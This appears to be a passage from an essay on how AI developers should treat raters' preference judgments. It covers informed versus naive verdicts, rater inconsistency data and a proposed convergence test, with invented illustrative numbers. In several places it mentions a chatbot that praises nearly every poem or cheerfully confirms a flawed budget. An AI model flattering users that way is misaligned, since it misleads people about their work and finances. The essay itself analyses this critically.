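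Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper in which Connie Rosati made a related argument that year, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing a character. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that no independent personality would remain to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

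Most rating tasks are more like the ice cream example. A rater who learns that the Sun looks white from space is still the same person, with one more fact. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to theories that require complete information, not to those that require only what a person is able to know, which is the most an experiment can supply.

The same difficulty arises when raters choose between assistants they will use for years, because using an assistant that long may change what they prefer. Someone used to a candid assistant may find praise cloying, and someone used to a flattering one may find criticism cruel. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who would prefer marriage if single but who, if married, would develop exacting ideals of marriage and wish to be single. This person has no stable point of view from which to judge which life is better. A researcher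 can at least check whether preferences depend on recent use by having people use each assistant for a month, in random order. If most of them prefer whichever they used last, their informed verdict depends on their recent experience and does not favour either assistant.

### Whether the informed self speaks for the rater

Rosati also doubts that people must care what their informed selves would want. In Norlin's example, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

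This matters when the help changes more than a rater's beliefs. Suppose a researcher gives raters a six-week poetry course, and they come out preferring severe criticism. They have learned facts about metre and cliché, but may also have picked up their teacher's tastes. Shemmer describes a similar case, in which a person's informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. The actual person may reasonably decline to follow. Shemmer proposes that the informed self's advice should count only if the actual person could in principle reasonably accept it, even if that means relying on someone trustworthy who understands the reasons.

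Researchers can ask naive raters about a version of this condition without revealing the correction. They could ask, "If you learned that a reply had left out a large cost, would you want to change your verdict?" Most people would presumably say yes. Fewer might say yes to "If a course made you dislike praise, would you want to change your verdict?" When naive raters accept a reason in advance, a verdict reversed for that reason is more likely to reflect their true preferences.

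Rosati also worries that these theories identify people with their current motives, even though their ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals can be among a person's motives. For example, a rater may enjoy flattery but also want to get better at taking criticism. The debriefing question about which reply an assistant should give lets such a rater express that ideal.

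### Why information should count in matters of taste

The philosopher David Enoch has challenged the reason for consulting an informed self. He argues that putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the right time were by definition whatever the watch showed, a fresh battery could not make the watch more accurate. Theories like Brandt's hold that a person's desires make things good for them, so Enoch asks what improved desires could be more accurate about.

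The question is easy to answer for a claim about the Sun, because the truth does not depend on the rater. It is harder for feedback on a poem, because no fact determines how much praise is correct. Sobel had earlier attacked full-information theories, but *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) defends them on this point, arguing that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. In a careful test of ice creams, people cleanse their palates so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the first flavour. This improves the test without assuming that any flavour is the right one to like.

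The same reasoning applies to a rater who takes a chatbot's praise for an honest opinion. The rater likes the idea of a sincere compliment, but the chatbot would have praised any poem. Telling the rater this corrects a false impression of the praise and leaves them free to like it anyway.

### Whether there is a rational rater underneath

Calling a preference "true" can suggest that it existed all along, hidden by the error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who assume this when they treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no one has explained how the inner agent forms its preferences.

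In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who were choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received a mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Removing every error might not reveal a true preference. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses whichever of cake or fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. If these facts do not establish which is better overall, he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever is more prominent. His choices would then depend on the display, just as Joe's do.

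Something similar could happen with raters who know everything relevant about a beginner's poem and two pieces of feedback on it. Suppose 62% of them choose the encouraging feedback when it appears first, but only 41% when it appears second. All of these raters are informed, and we have no reason to think one order reveals what they really want better than the other.

The objection is much weaker for errors of fact, as Infante and colleagues accept. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake because the cheapest tariff is the best one whatever the customer's tastes. A rater who wants the accurate reply but chooses the one with the yellow Sun has made the same kind of mistake. The choice between encouraging and blunt feedback is more like the coffee mug example.

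Infante and colleagues also question Savage's correction of his own choices in the Allais problem. Savage decided which choice to reverse by thinking of a third, simpler gamble and trusting his inclination about it. They see nothing wrong with this method, but no reason to think it was the only correct one. The same doubt applies when a researcher informs every rater in the same way, because informing them differently might have led to different verdicts.

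The critique has drawn replies. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom their critique had treated as a defender of the approach, does not fully endorse it. A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent if they rely on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. For example, a rater might want Amir to keep his savings, know that the cheerful reply hides a loss, and still say an assistant should give it. These attitudes conflict whether or not the rater has a perfectly rational inner agent. But the rater could resolve the conflict in more than one way, such as by deciding that Amir's savings matter less than his hopes. Deciding which resolution counts as the correction requires a normative assumption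 of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An economist modelling where unemployed people live may need one address for each person, though some have two homes and others have none. The economist then assigns an address more or less arbitrarily, without claiming it is the person's true home. A reward model likewise has to give each answer one number, even when raters waver. A developer can base that number on informed verdicts, as a sensible summary, without claiming that raters held those preferences all along.

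### Verdicts with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues provide evidence that some raters have nothing settled to uncover. They looked closely at 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same person had scored exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart, and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | What lies behind the verdict | Share of the 44 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
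| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 57% | A polite reply to a thank-you message scored 100 and 50 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstood the task or did not read carefully | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
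| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may not be fully formed | 2% | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

A rater might reasonably have seen the neutral reply about Kanye West as balanced one day and evasive the next.

These percentages do not describe ratings in general, because the sample contains only inconsistent ones. The categories also depend on the judgment of Ghafouri and colleagues, who asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange and counted all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

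To tell the categories apart, they propose four tests of consistency. The rater judges the same item at another time, judges the same content in different words, judges the same pair of answers in the opposite order, or judges several items that involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, the score for repeated items could be:

consistency over time = repeated items scored within 15 points of the first score / all repeated items

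Scores that change over time suggest a non-attitude, scores that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference, and scores that change with the order suggest that the rater is taking shortcuts. If a rater's answers to related items are inconsistent, the rater may have no position or may still be forming one.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how wording affects scores in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

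Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-judgment task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. That many repeats is enough to spot a rater who answers almost at random, but not to rank raters precisely. A rater who is consistent on 16 of 20 items could have a true consistency rate from about 58% to 92%.

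A consistent rater may still misunderstand what the question is asking. One person may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both could pass all four tests, and a correction would affect them very differently. Researchers have to ask raters what they took the word to mean.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Inconsistency matters more when it doesn't average out. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Adding more raters like those in the less consistent half would not cancel out their leniency.

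The measure of inconsistency behind this result is based on scores for related prompts, not repeated ones. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A value near 1 means the rater's scores for a theme were about as scattered as their scores for unrelated prompts.

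A careful rater could also get a high value. Two prompts about privacy may differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who scores one at 10 and the other at 90 may be responding to that difference. The filter may therefore have removed some careful raters along with those who had no view.

Splitting the raters also seems to change some labels by itself. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Comparing these counts with the count for a randomly chosen half would show how many labels flip only because the vote was close. The 18.6% is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it does not show that the new labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

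### Information can create a preference

A rater with no settled preference may base their answer on the correction or critique. The excess reversal rate can then count a new opinion as a corrected error.

Suppose 200 raters have no view on whether a beginner's poem should get encouraging or blunt feedback, and 100 choose each. When a control group judges again with no new information, 50% switch. In another group, 80% of those who chose the encouraging reply switch after reading a critique of it as too generous, and 80% of those who chose the blunt reply switch after reading a critique of it as too harsh. The excess reversal rate is 30 percentage points in both cases. Together, these results show that the critiques are swaying the raters, as in the earlier test with opposing critiques, though either result alone would look like evidence that many raters had made a mistake.

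In such a case, the naive verdict was not a mistake about the rater's own preference, and the informed verdict did not uncover a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that their tests can identify responses to leave out but can't supply a preference the rater doesn't have.

Constructed preferences fall in between. If a rater chooses the encouraging reply in 75% of settings, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be a real but weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. Information may improve such a preference by giving the rater better considerations to base it on. The developer should treat the result as weak, even if raters sound sure of it just after reading the correction.

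### Facts, tastes and values

On factual questions, ground truth takes precedence over any rater's judgment, however well informed the rater is. The Sun looks white from space, even if 90% of informed raters still preferred the reply that says it looks yellow. Their verdicts could be a reason to recheck the ground truth, but the result would depend on the evidence, not on how many raters agreed.

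There is no ground truth for how warm or blunt a reply should be. On such questions, the informed verdict is the best available evidence of the rater's true preference, because a naive rater may be approving of something the reply doesn't contain, such as a sincere compliment. The informed verdict still isn't proof, because the rater may have been persuaded by a one-sided critique, may be trying to please the researcher, or may have only just formed the opinion.

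Many answers mix questions of fact with questions of taste. In these cases, the developer can use ground truth to reject the inaccurate replies, then ask raters to choose between accurate ones that differ in tone. That way, raters' liking for warmth doesn't lead the developer to reward inaccurate replies.

Informed raters can also disagree about values without anyone being mistaken. Suppose 50 of 100 raters want an assistant to be candid with a grieving user, 50 want it to be gentle, and nearly all repeat their own answer a week later. These raters have real preferences, and a developer could respond by letting users choose.

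### A test of convergence

A developer can treat an informed verdict as a standard for training if it meets four conditions:

1. It agrees across different kinds of help. Separate groups receive, for example, the facts, more time or an expert's explanation. Three critiques by the same AI model count as one kind of help, because they may share the same error.
2. It holds on a later day. The same raters judge again after a week without rereading the help, which makes a passing mood or a wish to please the researcher less likely to explain the verdict.
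3. It survives arguments from the other side. Raters read the best available case for the answer they rejected, so that the verdict doesn't depend on which argument they happened to see.
4. It matches known truth on seeded items. These are similar items with errors that the researcher planted or already knew about, mixed in without warning. They show whether raters given this help can recognise an error when there is one.

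The researcher should set the limits before collecting data. The example below uses invented numbers. The share of raters choosing the flattering reply may differ by no more than 10 percentage points between kinds of help, or after the opposing argument. At least 85% of raters must give the same verdict a week later, and raters must judge at least 90% of seeded items correctly. Each group has 400 raters, because with 100 the margin of error on a difference could be as large as the 10-point limit.

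One item is Amir's café budget. One reply cheerfully confirms his profit, and the other warns him about the rent. Arithmetic shows which reply is accurate, but raters have to decide which one an assistant should give to someone so hopeful. The other item is a beginner's poem. One reply praises it warmly, and the other lists its faults.

| | Café budget | Beginner's poem |
|---|---|---|
| Naive verdicts for the flattering reply | 58% | 60% |
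| After learning the relevant facts | 14% | 52% |
| After 20 more minutes | 18% | 61% |
| After an expert's explanation | 12% | 31% |
| After the facts and an argument for the flattering reply | 17% | 74% |
| Raters who gave the same informed verdict a week later | 91% | 63% |
| Seeded items judged correctly | 94% | 92% |

The relevant facts are that Amir's budget leaves out rent and that the chatbot praises nearly every poem it receives. The argument for flattering Amir is that he needs confidence to open a café at all, and the argument for flattering the poet is that a beginner who reads a list of faults may give up writing.

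The café verdict passes because raters reach it whether they are told about the rent, find it themselves or hear about it from an accountant, and few change their minds when they read the opposing argument or return a week later. The developer has good reason to replace the naive verdicts with the informed ones. A misconception shared by the raters, the expert and the sources could still pass the first three conditions, and the seeded items would reveal it only if they included it.

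The poem verdict fails because support for the flattering reply ranges from 31% to 74% depending on what raters have just read. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the same raters did well on the seeded items, such as a reply that falsely praises a twelve-line poem as a perfect sonnet. As a group, they have no settled view on how gently to treat a beginner. The developer should leave this pair out of the training data and have the assistant ask users what kind of feedback they want, because the poem's author may have a preference that the raters lack.
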